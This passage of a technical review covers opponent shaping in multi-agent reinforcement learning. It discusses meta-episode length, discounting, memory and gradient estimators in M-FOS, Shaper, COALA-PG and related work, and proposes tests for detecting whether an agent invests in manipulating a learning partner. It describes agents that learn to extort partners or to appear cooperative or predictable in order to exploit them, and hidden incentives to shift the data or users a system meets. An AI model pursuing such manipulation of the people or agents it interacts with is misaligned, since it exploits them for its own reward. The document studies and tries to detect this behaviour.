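A limited search found no study that varies only M during training and measures investment. Two evaluations come close. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the number of rounds in each game after training and saw similar results, but that varies T. Khan and colleagues let trained shapers play on against a learning partner until the rewards settled, which took 1,000 inner episodes in their grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, twice the training length. Shaper's reward per inner episode fell from 22.4 to 21.9, and the partner's rose from 21.5 to 22.4. The shaper's influence therefore lasted well past the horizon it trained on, but this does not show whether a shaper trained with M = 50 would have learned to exert it.

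### LOLA with a longer look-ahead

The closest thing to a controlled test of length is an experiment by Meulemans and colleagues on LOLA, which looks ahead by one update of a naive learner. They used LOLA-DiCE, an improved version that can simulate several updates in a row. Two of these agents played the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Each agent copied the other's current policy, simulated a naive learner starting from that copy, and adjusted its own policy to do well against the resulting policy. The researchers varied the number of simulated updates, up to 20, and ran 64 random seeds.

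With few steps, the agents learned to cooperate, but with many, both earned little because each was trying to extort the other. Low rewards could also have meant that the agents had learned to defect, so the researchers froze a policy from the end of the 20-step training and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner came to cooperate on terms that favored the frozen policy, which showed that the policy was extortionate.

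Meulemans and colleagues attribute the change to how far the simulated learner drifts from the real partner. After one or two steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the other LOLA agent, which doesn't give in to extortion, so the gradient favours cooperating with it. After 20 steps, the simulated learner has given in, so each agent optimises against a partner that is more compliant than the real one.

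The remedy fits this explanation. The researchers mixed in the plain gradient, which improves an agent's return against the partner's current policy and ignores learning altogether. This raised the rewards of the agents with long look-aheads. The plain gradient needed more weight as the look-ahead grew:

| Imagined steps | Weight on LOLA gradient | Weight on plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
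| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The number of look-ahead steps is not equivalent to M. LOLA only imagines its partner taking these steps, and the real partner, another LOLA agent, never takes them. LOLA also scores only the return after the last imagined step, whereas a cross-episode objective adds up the returns along the way. A LOLA agent with 20 steps therefore ignores early losses accepted for later gains, which a cross-episode objective would count. The step size also differed, at 10 for the one-step agents and 5 for the rest.

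Looking further ahead made agents better at extorting a naive learner but worsened results when both agents looked ahead. The effect of lengthening the meta-episode may also depend on the partner. A designer who lengthens it should measure both pairings, because a gain against naive learners could come with a loss between shapers.

### The outer discount, and objectives with no fixed end

Lu and colleagues use an outer discount of 0.99 when they train M-FOS with PPO. Over 100 inner episodes, this gives the last one a weight of 0.37, and all 100 together count as much as 63 undiscounted episodes. The Coin Game has only 16 inner episodes, so the last one has a weight of 0.86.

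In methods that use a single network, the discount usually applies to every move, so even a value close to 1 can remove most of the horizon. Meulemans and colleagues tried 0.999 and 1, and settled on 1. In CleanUp-lite, where an inner episode has 64 moves, 0.999 per move would have given an outer discount of 0.938, and the hundredth inner episode would have counted for less than 0.2% as much as the first. The investment in Chicken worked out earlier is worthwhile only if the outer discount is above about 0.969, so it would not be worthwhile at that setting. It could be with 10 moves per inner episode, because 0.999 per move then gives an outer discount of 0.990.

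A similar mistake can happen at the reset. Reinforcement-learning code normally stops summing rewards when the environment signals the end of an episode. If the shaper's training code does this after each inner episode, the shaper's objective covers only one inner episode, whatever M is. Meulemans and colleagues make their training code ignore the signal.

A designer can also do without M in the objective. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, score a pair of policies by the returns of all the policies that later learning will lead to. With V(φ, ψ) as the agent's return from one play of the game, this *meta-value* U satisfies

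$$U(\phi, \psi) = V(\phi, \psi) + \gamma \, U(\phi', \psi')$$

where φ′ and ψ′ are the two players' policies after their next updates and γ is the outer discount. The agent moves its own policy a small step in the direction that raises U. A neural network estimates U from finite stretches of learning, by making its estimate at each step agree with the current return plus γ times its estimate at the next. The sum has no last term, so the agent never reaches an inner episode in which investing is pointless.

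Cooijmans and colleagues varied the discount factor γ in a game where each player picks one number. Apart from a small penalty term, each player earns about 0 if both numbers are low and about 4 if both are high. A player that goes high alone falls to about −4, but once its number is past the midpoint, the other player gains by going up too. Moving first is therefore an investment. Ordinary gradient learners end at whichever outcome is nearer to their starting point. Raising γ let more starting points lead to the better outcome, and above 0.9 all those in the surveyed area did. LOLA increased the number only slightly, and a larger look-ahead step barely helped. This is good evidence that the discount can determine whether players invest, although the researchers recorded only where learning ended, not how much payoff the players lost along the way.

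An objective with no fixed end can still lead to extortion. In the prisoner's dilemma, the meta-value agent averaged −0.55, almost exactly what M-FOS earned, while the naive learner it played against averaged −2.00. The method also requires access to the partner's parameters during training, and Cooijmans and colleagues say its main weakness is scaling to neural-network policies.

They also warn that γ is hard to interpret because its meaning changes with the learning rate. If a designer halves the partner's step size, each update changes the partner about half as much, so the same γ covers only half as much of the partner's learning. To cover as much as before, the designer has to replace γ with its square root, for example raising it from 0.9 to about 0.949.

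Changing γ also changes the size of the objective, which complicates comparisons between discounts. A constant return of 1 adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the gradient can become ten times larger, which acts like a higher learning rate. Cooijmans and colleagues multiply each return by 1 − γ to cancel this effect.

### What the shaper remembers after a reset

The span of the shaper's memory is set separately from the span of its objective. An agent can optimise across episodes even if it forgets everything at each reset, because training can still find a fixed policy that raises its reward by changing how the partner behaves. The Good Shepherd works this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues measured a reward of −1.0 per move for the Good Shepherd and −1.3 for its naive partner. Shaper, which remembers earlier inner episodes, scored −0.1 and left its partner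 with −2.8, which is worse than mutual defection.

Shaper's memory is the hidden state of its recurrent network, a list of numbers that the network updates after every move and keeps unchanged at each reset.

One complication is that the partner learns from B copies of the game at once, while each of Shaper's hidden states follows only one copy. A single hidden state may therefore miss much of the play that determined the partner's update. Khan and colleagues blend each state h with the average over all the copies:

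$$h_b \leftarrow \lambda \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} h_j + (1 - \lambda)\, h_b$$

Here λ sets how much information the copies share. In their matrix games, averaging helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference to Shaper. Averaging may matter more where the copies differ widely, for example because their rewards differ.

To find out whether memory across resets matters, Khan and colleagues cleared Shaper's hidden state after every inner episode of matching pennies. The result depended on the length of the inner episode:

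| Moves per inner episode | Memory kept | Memory cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 per move | 0.0 per move |
| 100 | 0.5 per move | 0.5 per move |

Two moves reveal almost nothing about how the partner currently plays, so an agent that starts afresh each inner episode can't exploit the partner. In 100 moves, the agent can work out the partner's policy again and still have time to exploit it. (This agent lacks the memory between inner episodes that the paper's text calls "context", although the results table labels it as lacking "history".) Clearing a shaper's memory is therefore a weak safeguard when inner episodes are long. To test whether a shaper relies on what it learned earlier, a designer should use short inner episodes.

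Memory also lets a shaper stop investing once it has become useless. In another test, the partner stopped learning after two inner episodes, which had never happened in training. Shaper switched to defecting, whether the frozen partner was cooperating or defecting, and averaged −0.8 per move in the prisoner's dilemma. The Good Shepherd kept playing its shaping policy and averaged −1.25.

### Whether the shaper can count

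Even when M is fixed, the shaper may be unable to detect that the end is near. In the matrix games of Lu and colleagues, the meta-policy is a network without memory or an episode counter, and its only inputs are the two players' latest policies. Given the same pair of policies, it would output the same next policy in inner episode 5 as in inner episode 95. Its behaviour near the end can change only if the policies change. If an agent in such a setup doesn't turn against its partner at the end, that gives no evidence about whether it was investing.

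Recurrent shapers can learn to count resets, and ShapeLLM can read the number of resets almost directly from the running count of outcomes in its prompt. With five games of 20 rounds each, outcome counts that add up to close to 80 mean that the last game is beginning. The total runs slightly low because it excludes rounds with an illegal move, about 2% of the prisoner's dilemma rounds in Garcia Segura and colleagues' evaluation. It is unclear whether a small language model adds up the counts, but a designer could test this by changing them in the prompt while keeping the partner the same.

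A designer who wants to test whether behaviour changes near the end of the meta-episode should give the shaper an explicit counter. Ending the meta-episode at random removes the incentive to betray the partner in the last episode but keeps the incentive to invest.

### Swapping partners between inner episodes

Swapping partners goes further, since it stops the shaper from benefiting later from how it has changed its partner. The idea comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which is about systems that can improve their scores by changing the people or data they will meet later, such as a news recommender that makes its users easier to predict. The incentive to do this is *hidden* if the learning algorithm never learns to act on it, even though doing so would improve the score. Krueger et al. showed that adding an outer loop of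 meta-learning can reveal the incentive without changing the rewards.

Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next step by 1 point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so an agent passes the test if it mostly defects. Policy-gradient learners without an outer loop almost always passed.

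Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations often cooperated. More frequent replacement also increased cooperation, even though the ranking used each agent's reward at a single step. The researchers suggest that an agent cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. With a different outer loop, which added up rewards over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

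Setting the horizon to one step therefore does not reliably prevent investment. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs without any outer loop. In the shaping setup, a designer might train agents with M = 1 and then keep those that score best after a long run with the same partners. That selection could favour agents that invest, even though no agent's training objective rewards investing.

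The remedy, *context swapping*, runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the interval between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor. In the prisoner's dilemma test, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without meta-learning, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and the shortest interval. Swapping did not work in the simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further.

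For shapers, the equivalent is to change partners after every inner episode, with at least M partners in rotation so that none repeats within the meta-episode. With fewer, swapping only shortens the shaper's horizon with each partner. A shaper that cycles through four partners over 20 inner episodes still meets each of them five times. Partners must not share weights or memory, or what one learns about the shaper will carry over to the others. The shapers' returns must also stay separate. If several copies of one shaper rotate through the partners and the optimiser maximises their combined return, training still favours building a reputation with a partner, because another copy benefits from it later.

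Swapping partners can suppress cooperation in the test itself. A shaper that will never meet its partner again has no reason to exploit the partner's learning or to teach it anything useful. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested shapers in the stag hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In matching pennies, the same training loop gave the shaper 0.99 and its partner −0.99. Swapping partners would remove the incentive behind both results.

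Changing the shaper's reward is more selective. In one experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the cross-episode objective in the prisoner's dilemma but raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome. They left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. Every run ended in mutual cooperation, and the naive learner averaged 2.86 per round, compared with 1 against another naive learner and 0.10 against a shaper with the ordinary payoffs.

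## Making the training signal count later episodes

The shaper is trained to maximise a cross-episode objective, but the optimiser works from an estimate of how to improve that objective. If the estimate gives too little weight to later inner episodes, training produces a short-sighted agent, whatever value M has. Meulemans and colleagues found this fault in the M-FOS learning rule for sampled play, where it comes from the batch of games that the partner learns from.

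### How a batch dilutes one action

Suppose a naive learner plays B copies of each inner episode, and the shaper gives up c points in one copy by changing a single action.

1. The other B − 1 copies carry on as before, because the copies don't interact during an inner episode.
2. The partner's update is an average over B copies and only one of them has changed, so the update changes by 1/B of what it would if the partner had learned from that copy alone.
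3. In the next inner episode, all B copies face the same slightly changed partner. If learning from that copy alone would have raised the shaper's later return by d, the return in every copy now rises by about d/B, and so does the batch average.
4. The loss of c fell in one copy, so it lowers the batch average for the current inner episode by c/B.

The loss and the later gain both shrink by a factor of the batch size, B. As long as the learning rule shrinks both, the batch size doesn't affect whether the action is worthwhile.

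### Two learning rules that differ by one factor

A *policy gradient* makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. Let π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h) be the probability that the shaper takes action a after history h, which covers all inner episodes so far. For move l in copy b, let C be the shaper's reward in that copy from this move to the end of the current inner episode. Let F be its total reward in all later inner episodes, averaged over the B copies. The method of Meulemans and colleagues, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), uses

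$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_l^b \mid h_l^b)\left(\frac{1}{B}\,C_l^b + F_l\right)\right]$$

where J is the shaper's return over the whole meta-episode, averaged over the copies. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this is the exact gradient of J. The current rewards of the other copies drop out because the action cannot affect them before the partner updates. After the update it can affect every copy, so F includes them all.

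The M-FOS rule has the same form, but the term in brackets is

$$C_l^b + F_l$$

Without the factor 1/B, the current inner episode counts B times too much. Lu and colleagues don't explain in their paper how M-FOS handles the partner's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published code.

They also tested a *batch-unaware* rule, which treats each copy as a separate game and credits an action only with later rewards in the same copy. This rule divides everything by B, so the later gain, which the partner's averaging has already divided by B, is divided by B again.

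The following example uses invented numbers. The partner learns from B = 16 copies, and 19 inner episodes remain after the current one. An action loses 2 points now and raises the batch average in each later inner episode by 0.2/16, or 0.0125.

| Rule | Loss now | Later gain | Net signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | 2/16 = 0.125 | 19 × 0.0125 = 0.2375 | +0.1125 |
| M-FOS rule | 2 | 0.2375 | −1.7625 |
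| Batch-unaware | 0.125 | 0.2375/16 = 0.0148 | −0.1102 |

The action raises the true objective, but the M-FOS rule trains the shaper to avoid it. The batch-unaware rule has the same error in the same proportion, with a signal one-sixteenth the size. The action raises the true objective if at least 11 inner episodes remain after the current one, but the M-FOS rule trains the shaper to take it only if at least 161 remain.

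The M-FOS rule reduces the weight of all later inner episodes equally relative to the one in progress, a pattern economists call present bias. An outer discount, by contrast, reduces the weight of distant inner episodes more than that of near ones. Designers often enlarge the batch to make the partner's update less noisy, but this makes the present bias worse.

The correction applies only when the partner learns from the batch during the meta-episode. If the partner is another shaper with fixed weights, the copies stay independent and the ordinary policy gradient is correct. Training code for a pool with both kinds of partner therefore has to switch between the corrected and ordinary gradients depending on the partner. Meulemans and colleagues also left the factor 1/B out of the network that predicts future reward, because a large B would make the network's target almost insensitive to the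 current inner episode. They applied the factor afterwards, when calculating how much better each action was than expected.

A designer can check for the fault by measuring how much of the gradient comes from current returns and how much from later ones. Meulemans and colleagues did this in the prisoner's dilemma, using 2,048 meta-episodes per update to reduce noise. The two contributions were balanced under COALA-PG, but under the other two rules the contribution from later returns was tiny compared with that from current returns.

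### What the factor changes in behaviour

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether the factor matters in practice by training shapers against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with M = 20, T = 10 and B = 16. The shapers used the same recurrent network for every learning rule, and each trained for 3,000 updates. The naive learners had the same kind of network, but their memory covered only the current inner episode. The researchers searched for the best training settings for each rule separately and found the same settings for all of them, so only the learning rule differed. They then ran five new seeds.

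Agents trained with COALA-PG earned considerably more than the others. They kept defection low early in the meta-episode and exploited the learner towards the end. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start, and those trained with the batch-unaware rule performed identically. Meulemans and colleagues show in their equations, and in their explanations elsewhere, that the M-FOS rule gives too little weight to future returns, though they write the opposite in one sentence about these experiments.

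Defecting rarely early on gives up immediate reward, so it is probably an investment in later reward. The late exploitation also fits the end-of-horizon prediction, although the researchers didn't retrain with a different M to see whether the timing of the exploitation changed.

The results in CleanUp-lite, with M = 100 and B = 32, support the same conclusion. Players in this game can "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five moves. COALA-PG agents taught naive partners to zap less and clean more, and earned more than agents trained with the other rules. The naive partners earned more too. This comparison is less controlled because the learning rates and reward scaling also differed between the rules.

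A correct gradient does not guarantee good results against unfamiliar partners. Lee and colleagues built their own version of COALA-PG and entered it in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with eight other methods, where it came last.

### Why M-FOS still worked with exact returns

Lu and colleagues' shapers did learn to exploit naive learners in matrix games, because exact returns avoid the problem. The shaper chose a whole inner policy at once, and the partner updated by following the exact gradient against that policy. No single move's effect was averaged away, so current and later returns were on the same scale.

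In the example, this is like taking the action with the immediate loss in all 16 copies. The batch average falls by 2 now and rises by 0.2 in each of the 19 later inner episodes, which adds up to a gain of 3.8.

With exact returns, the choice of optimiser also mattered less. In Lu and colleagues' tests against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS scored −0.51 per move with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and −0.745 with the genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best performers. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm did better, scoring −0.73 to PPO's −1.03. With either optimiser, M-FOS scored 0.97 against a naive learner in Chicken. So a policy gradient can train a shaper over 100 inner episodes when the returns are exact.

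The Coin Game results are harder to reconcile with the fault. Lu and colleagues used PPO on sampled play with a batch of 512, so the reconstructed rule should have left later returns with almost no influence. M-FOS nevertheless scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62, and the learner came to pick up more coins of its own colour. One possible explanation is that grabbing coins both shapes the learner and raises the agent's current return, so the agent sacrifices little. Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could hold back a beginner's learning just by reaching the coins first. A high score in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that the agent gave up any current return.

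### Scoring the whole meta-episode at once

Khan and colleagues avoided crediting individual actions altogether by training Shaper with *evolution strategies*. This method adds random noise to the shaper's parameters to make many slightly different versions, and each version plays a whole meta-episode. The optimiser then moves the parameters towards the versions that earned more:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\beta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

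Here n is the number of versions, ε<sub>i</sub> is the random noise for version i, σ is the size of the noise, β is the step size, and R is the version's total return over the meta-episode. Because R is a total, the current inner episode gets no extra weight. In the example, a version that takes the costly action in every copy scores 1.8 points higher, and the parameters move towards it.

Khan and colleagues chose evolution strategies because earlier work had found that this method does better than policy gradients over long horizons. They also trained M-FOS with each method against naive learners in three grid games. The table gives the shaper's average reward per inner episode and, for comparison, the first player's reward when both players are naive learners.

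| Game | M-FOS, evolution strategies | M-FOS, PPO | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 3.13 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Grid prisoner's dilemma | 15.49 | 7.42 | 5.56 |
| Grid matching pennies | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

In the grid prisoner's dilemma, the version trained with PPO earned only slightly more than a naive learner. Overweighting the current return would produce this result, but the two optimisers also differ in how they explore and handle noise. The experiment by Meulemans and colleagues better isolates the effect of the weighting.

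Evolution strategies need much more play, because a whole meta-episode yields only one score. For the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds of training with 1,000 versions of the agent in each, and every version played 100 inner episodes of 100 moves. That is 50 billion moves, not counting parallel copies, compared with about 77 million for COALA-PG, which used shorter meta-episodes. Neither paper reports how little training would have been enough. Although Shaper's network was small, with 1,104 parameters in the matrix games and 21,896 in the grid games, training in the grid prisoner's dilemma took about five days on eight GPUs.

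Lee and colleagues use a method between the two. Their system, DUOS, trains a network to act as the shaper's learning rule. In matrix games, the network takes the play from each inner episode as input and outputs changes to the five probabilities in the shaper's policy. Differentiating through a hundred updates is unreliable, because learning can amplify small changes until the gradient explodes. Instead, they add noise to each policy change and reinforce the changes that lead to higher returns later. They compare each meta-episode with three others that start from the same policies. The noise applies to a whole policy change and the training returns are exact, so no batch dilutes the training signal.

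The weights in DUOS's objective still favour early results. Lee and colleagues average the shaper's mean return over four horizons, of 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, so that the rule adapts quickly. All four horizons include the first policies, but only the longest includes the last. The policy after update 100 consequently gets one-sixteenth of the weight of the policy after update 1:

$$\frac{1/101}{1/11 + 1/26 + 1/51 + 1/101} \approx \frac{1}{16}$$

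An investment that pays off only near the end is therefore worth much less than M = 100 suggests.

A correct training signal also helps little if the agent cannot represent the behaviour that the signal favours. In the Coin Game, DUOS can only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. Training settled on multipliers of about 1, so the agent became an ordinary learner even though its objective counted later episodes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the restricted form of the update rule.

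### How much experience a longer meta-episode needs

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* gives a theoretical limit on how much experience a simplified M-FOS needs when its partner is a naive learner. This version rounds policies to a grid and stores a separate value for every situation in a table. If the shaper's input is the record of past play, the number of steps on which it can still be clearly worse than the best policy is at most of the order of

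$$\frac{(|S||A|)^{2nh}\,D}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the underlying game, n is the number of players, and D depends on how finely the grid divides the policies. ε is the required accuracy, apart from a fixed rounding error, and γ is the outer discount. The length of the record, h, is M × T, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the meta-episode. In one-shot matching pennies, with one state, two actions and two players, each extra step multiplies the bound by 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.

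The researchers tested this by letting the shaper see only the last two, three or four steps of play, with three seeds for each setting. They report that learning time grew in line with the predicted factor of 16 for each added step. But the formula is an upper bound for a method that learns about each history separately, and a recurrent network can generalise between similar histories. The 200 moves of COALA-PG's meta-episode would multiply the bound by about 10<sup>241</sup>, yet Meulemans and colleagues trained their agents with about 1.2 billion moves.

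If the shaper's input is the two players' policies instead, h disappears from the bound. The bound still depends on the horizon through the discount, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a million times larger at the same ε. The table also grows exponentially with the size of the policies, and the researchers couldn't fit it in memory even for one-shot matching pennies.

A designer who can't observe the partner's policy can still replace the full record of play with a summary. Garcia Segura and colleagues do this by putting a running count of outcomes in their shaper's prompt. After 100 rounds of a game with four possible outcomes, there are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible histories but only 176,851 possible sets of counts. But the counts leave out the order of events, so a partner that has just begun to cooperate can look the same as one that has just stopped.

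## When the agent looks cooperative or predictable in order to exploit

With a long horizon and a correct training signal, a shaper can learn to invest, but an observer can't tell from its moves alone whether it has. An agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma may be playing its best reply to a partner that reciprocates, or it may have trained badly. It may also be *appearing exploitable*, which means behaving so that the partner wrongly learns that cooperating with the agent, or betting on it, is safe.

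### A procedure for detecting investment

The papers on M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM each report parts of the following procedure, but none reports all of it.

1. Plot the returns of the agent and its partner for each inner episode, and save both policies each time.
2. For each inner episode, freeze the partner's policy and calculate the best return that any agent could earn against it in one inner episode. Subtract the agent's actual return to get its *shortfall*.
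3. Check that the partner's policy then changes in a way that raises the agent's later returns.
4. Retrain the agent with M = 1, so that its objective covers a single inner episode, and see whether the shortfall disappears.

In the notation used earlier, the shortfall in inner episode m is

$$I_m = \max_{\phi} V(\phi, \psi_m) - V(\phi_m, \psi_m)$$

This is the size of the investment if steps 3 and 4 confirm that the agent is investing.

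The plot in step 1 is necessary because an average over the meta-episode hides the order of losses and gains. Lee and colleagues, for example, plot rewards and the frequency of each outcome over the first 50 matches against a naive learner. But a return that starts low and rises is weak evidence, because an agent still working out how its partner plays produces the same curve.

In step 2, the analyst has to freeze the partner's policy, not its recorded moves. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the agent always cooperates, so both earn −1 per move. The agent is already playing its best reply, except on the last move, because tit-for-tat would answer each defection with a defection. If the analyst held the partner's recorded moves fixed, defecting would wrongly seem to earn 0 on every move. *External regret*, the measure defined earlier for no-regret learners, has this problem. It treats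 the sequence of losses as fixed and so doesn't fully capture how an opponent adapts, as Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*.

A shortfall can also arise without any investment. An agent that can't predict its partner's latest update will sometimes play the best reply to an outdated policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues found another cause in language-model agents, which sometimes learned to output illegal moves when training was unstable. These moves incurred a penalty but made future returns easier to predict.

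Step 3 needs a comparison because a learning partner changes no matter what the agent does. The designer can start a second partner from the same weights and let it learn against an agent that always plays its best reply. The designer can also check whether the partner is able to learn at all, because a skilled opponent can prevent this in the Coin Game. To control for skill, Khan and colleagues trained two naive learners together, froze one, and trained a new learner against it. The frozen agent earned 0.70 per inner episode in the Coin Game, where Shaper earned 4.63, and 6.33 in the grid prisoner's dilemma, where Shaper earned 22.44, so skill explains little of Shaper's advantage. When they changed the Coin Game so that each player saw the grid centred on itself, new learners collected about as many coins as their skilled opponents.

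Step 4 helps to distinguish investment from slow adaptation and poor training, because those two would also affect an agent trained with M = 1. But if the partner resets after every inner episode, that agent meets only partners at the start of their learning, so the comparison changes both the partners and the horizon. A cleaner control lets the partner keep learning across the same M inner episodes but sums the agent's rewards only within each episode, deliberately reproducing the coding mistake described earlier.

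The result of step 4 can mislead in both directions. Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting agents on their scores can favour investment even when each agent's own objective is short-sighted. They also call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would acquire the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. An agent with no shortfall is not pursuing the incentive to invest, but it might start to with more training.

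A designer can check the training code on a problem where investment is easy to see. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases the current error but makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by ignoring this opportunity, but adding population-based training could make it fail often.

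Stopping the partner's learning partway through a meta-episode is a test that takes less compute than retraining. In the test described earlier, Shaper then switched to defection. But an agent that continues as before may still have been influencing the partner's learning for later gain, because an agent with a fixed policy, such as the Good Shepherd, cannot respond when the partner stops learning.

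### What the scores reveal about cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma of Lu and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues also use, each act of cooperation costs the cooperator 1 point and gives the other player 2. The two average scores therefore determine how often each player cooperated. If the agent averages V per move and its partner W, then

$$\text{agent's rate} = \frac{(V+2) + 2(W+2)}{3}, \qquad \text{partner's rate} = \frac{2(V+2) + (W+2)}{3}$$

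In Garcia Segura and colleagues' version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, so a similar calculation works. Every partner in the table below is a naive learner. Lu and colleagues' results use exact returns, Khan and colleagues' use sampled play, and the last row is ShapeLLM.

| Agent | Agent's score | Partner's score | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
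| M-FOS, exact returns | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| LOLA, exact returns | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| Naive learner, exact returns | −1.98 | −1.98 | 2% | 2% |
| Shaper, sampled play | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | 100% |
| M-FOS, sampled play | −0.6 | −2.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Good Shepherd, sampled play | −1.0 | −1.3 | 80% | 90% |
| ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3% | over 99% |

The rates for sampled play are accurate only to about 5 percentage points, because Khan and colleagues rounded the scores to one decimal place.

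### M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma

The learner facing M-FOS cooperated on about 95% of moves and averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. A fixed extortion strategy could not keep a learner below −2 once the learner had found its best reply, so M-FOS must have been exploiting the learner's slow adaptation.

In Lu and colleagues' plots of the policies, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat and keeps to it until the learner is sufficiently cooperative. It then switches repeatedly between defecting and an extortion-like policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner. The learner's policy oscillates in response. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains that the learner's gradient steps are too small to reach the best reply in one update, so each switch to defection earns M-FOS extra points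 before the learner adapts.

The learner is especially slow to abandon cooperation once it cooperates reliably. If a sigmoid sets its probability of cooperating, p, the policy gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so the same incentive to defect changes the policy's parameters about a fifth as much. Across all 100 inner episodes, the learner defects only about as many times as it would in five episodes of constant defection.

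Lu and colleagues didn't measure shortfalls, but a simple case shows what to expect from step 2. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability p whatever happened on the previous move. The best reply within one inner episode is to defect on every move, and each time the agent cooperates it gives up 1 point. Tit-for-tat cooperates about as often as the learner does, so its shortfall is about p per move. Against a learner that starts near p = 0.5, M-FOS therefore gives up roughly half a point per move in the first inner episode. Later, its shortfall should be close to zero whenever it defects against a cooperating learner, and should rise again when it returns to the extortion-like policy to restore the learner's cooperation.

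There is no M = 1 version of M-FOS, so the closest comparison is LOLA, which looks one update ahead. LOLA averaged −1.30, even though it knew exactly how the learner would update. M-FOS's longer horizon probably explains much of the difference, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The COALA-PG agents of Meulemans and colleagues similarly defect little early and exploit late.

### Looking predictable in matching pennies

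In matching pennies, the equivalent of appearing cooperative is appearing predictable. The shaper wins when the two coins match and the learner wins when they differ. If the shaper keeps choosing tails, the learner moves towards heads, and the shaper can then switch to heads and win.

In the invented example below, the learner changes its probability of heads by 0.1 each inner episode, in whichever direction would have earned it more.

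| Inner episode | Learner's probability of heads | Shaper plays | Shaper's return | Best reply earns | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Tails | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Heads | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Heads | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The learner then returns to 0.5 and the cycle can repeat. The shaper accepts a shortfall in inner episode 2 and averages 0.1 per move over the four inner episodes. But a short-sighted agent could earn just as much without any shortfall. It would play tails while the learner is at 0.5, when either choice earns nothing, and heads once the learner reaches 0.6. This earns 0.2 every second inner episode, which also averages 0.1.

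A positive score in matching pennies is therefore not enough to show investment. M-FOS averaged 0.20 against a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA. In Lu and colleagues' plots, LOLA gradually settles into random play, which protects it from exploitation but also prevents it from winning. M-FOS instead keeps the learner moving in a cycle and stays one step ahead. It may be luring the learner into predictable play, or just anticipating updates the learner would have made anyway. It can anticipate them because it sees both players' previous policies, which fully determine the learner's next one. Measuring the shortfall would help distinguish these explanations.

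Shaper's score of 0.9 means its choice matched the learner's on 95% of moves. M-FOS scored 0.8 in the same version of the game. Both scores are possible only if the learner is highly predictable despite its repeated updates.

### Shaper's results and an investment that doesn't look cooperative

Khan and colleagues evaluated their agents on 20 randomised partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper's partner earned 0.8 points per move less than it could have guaranteed by defecting. They describe their scores as converged rewards per step, a single figure that doesn't show how much Shaper gave up in the early inner episodes.

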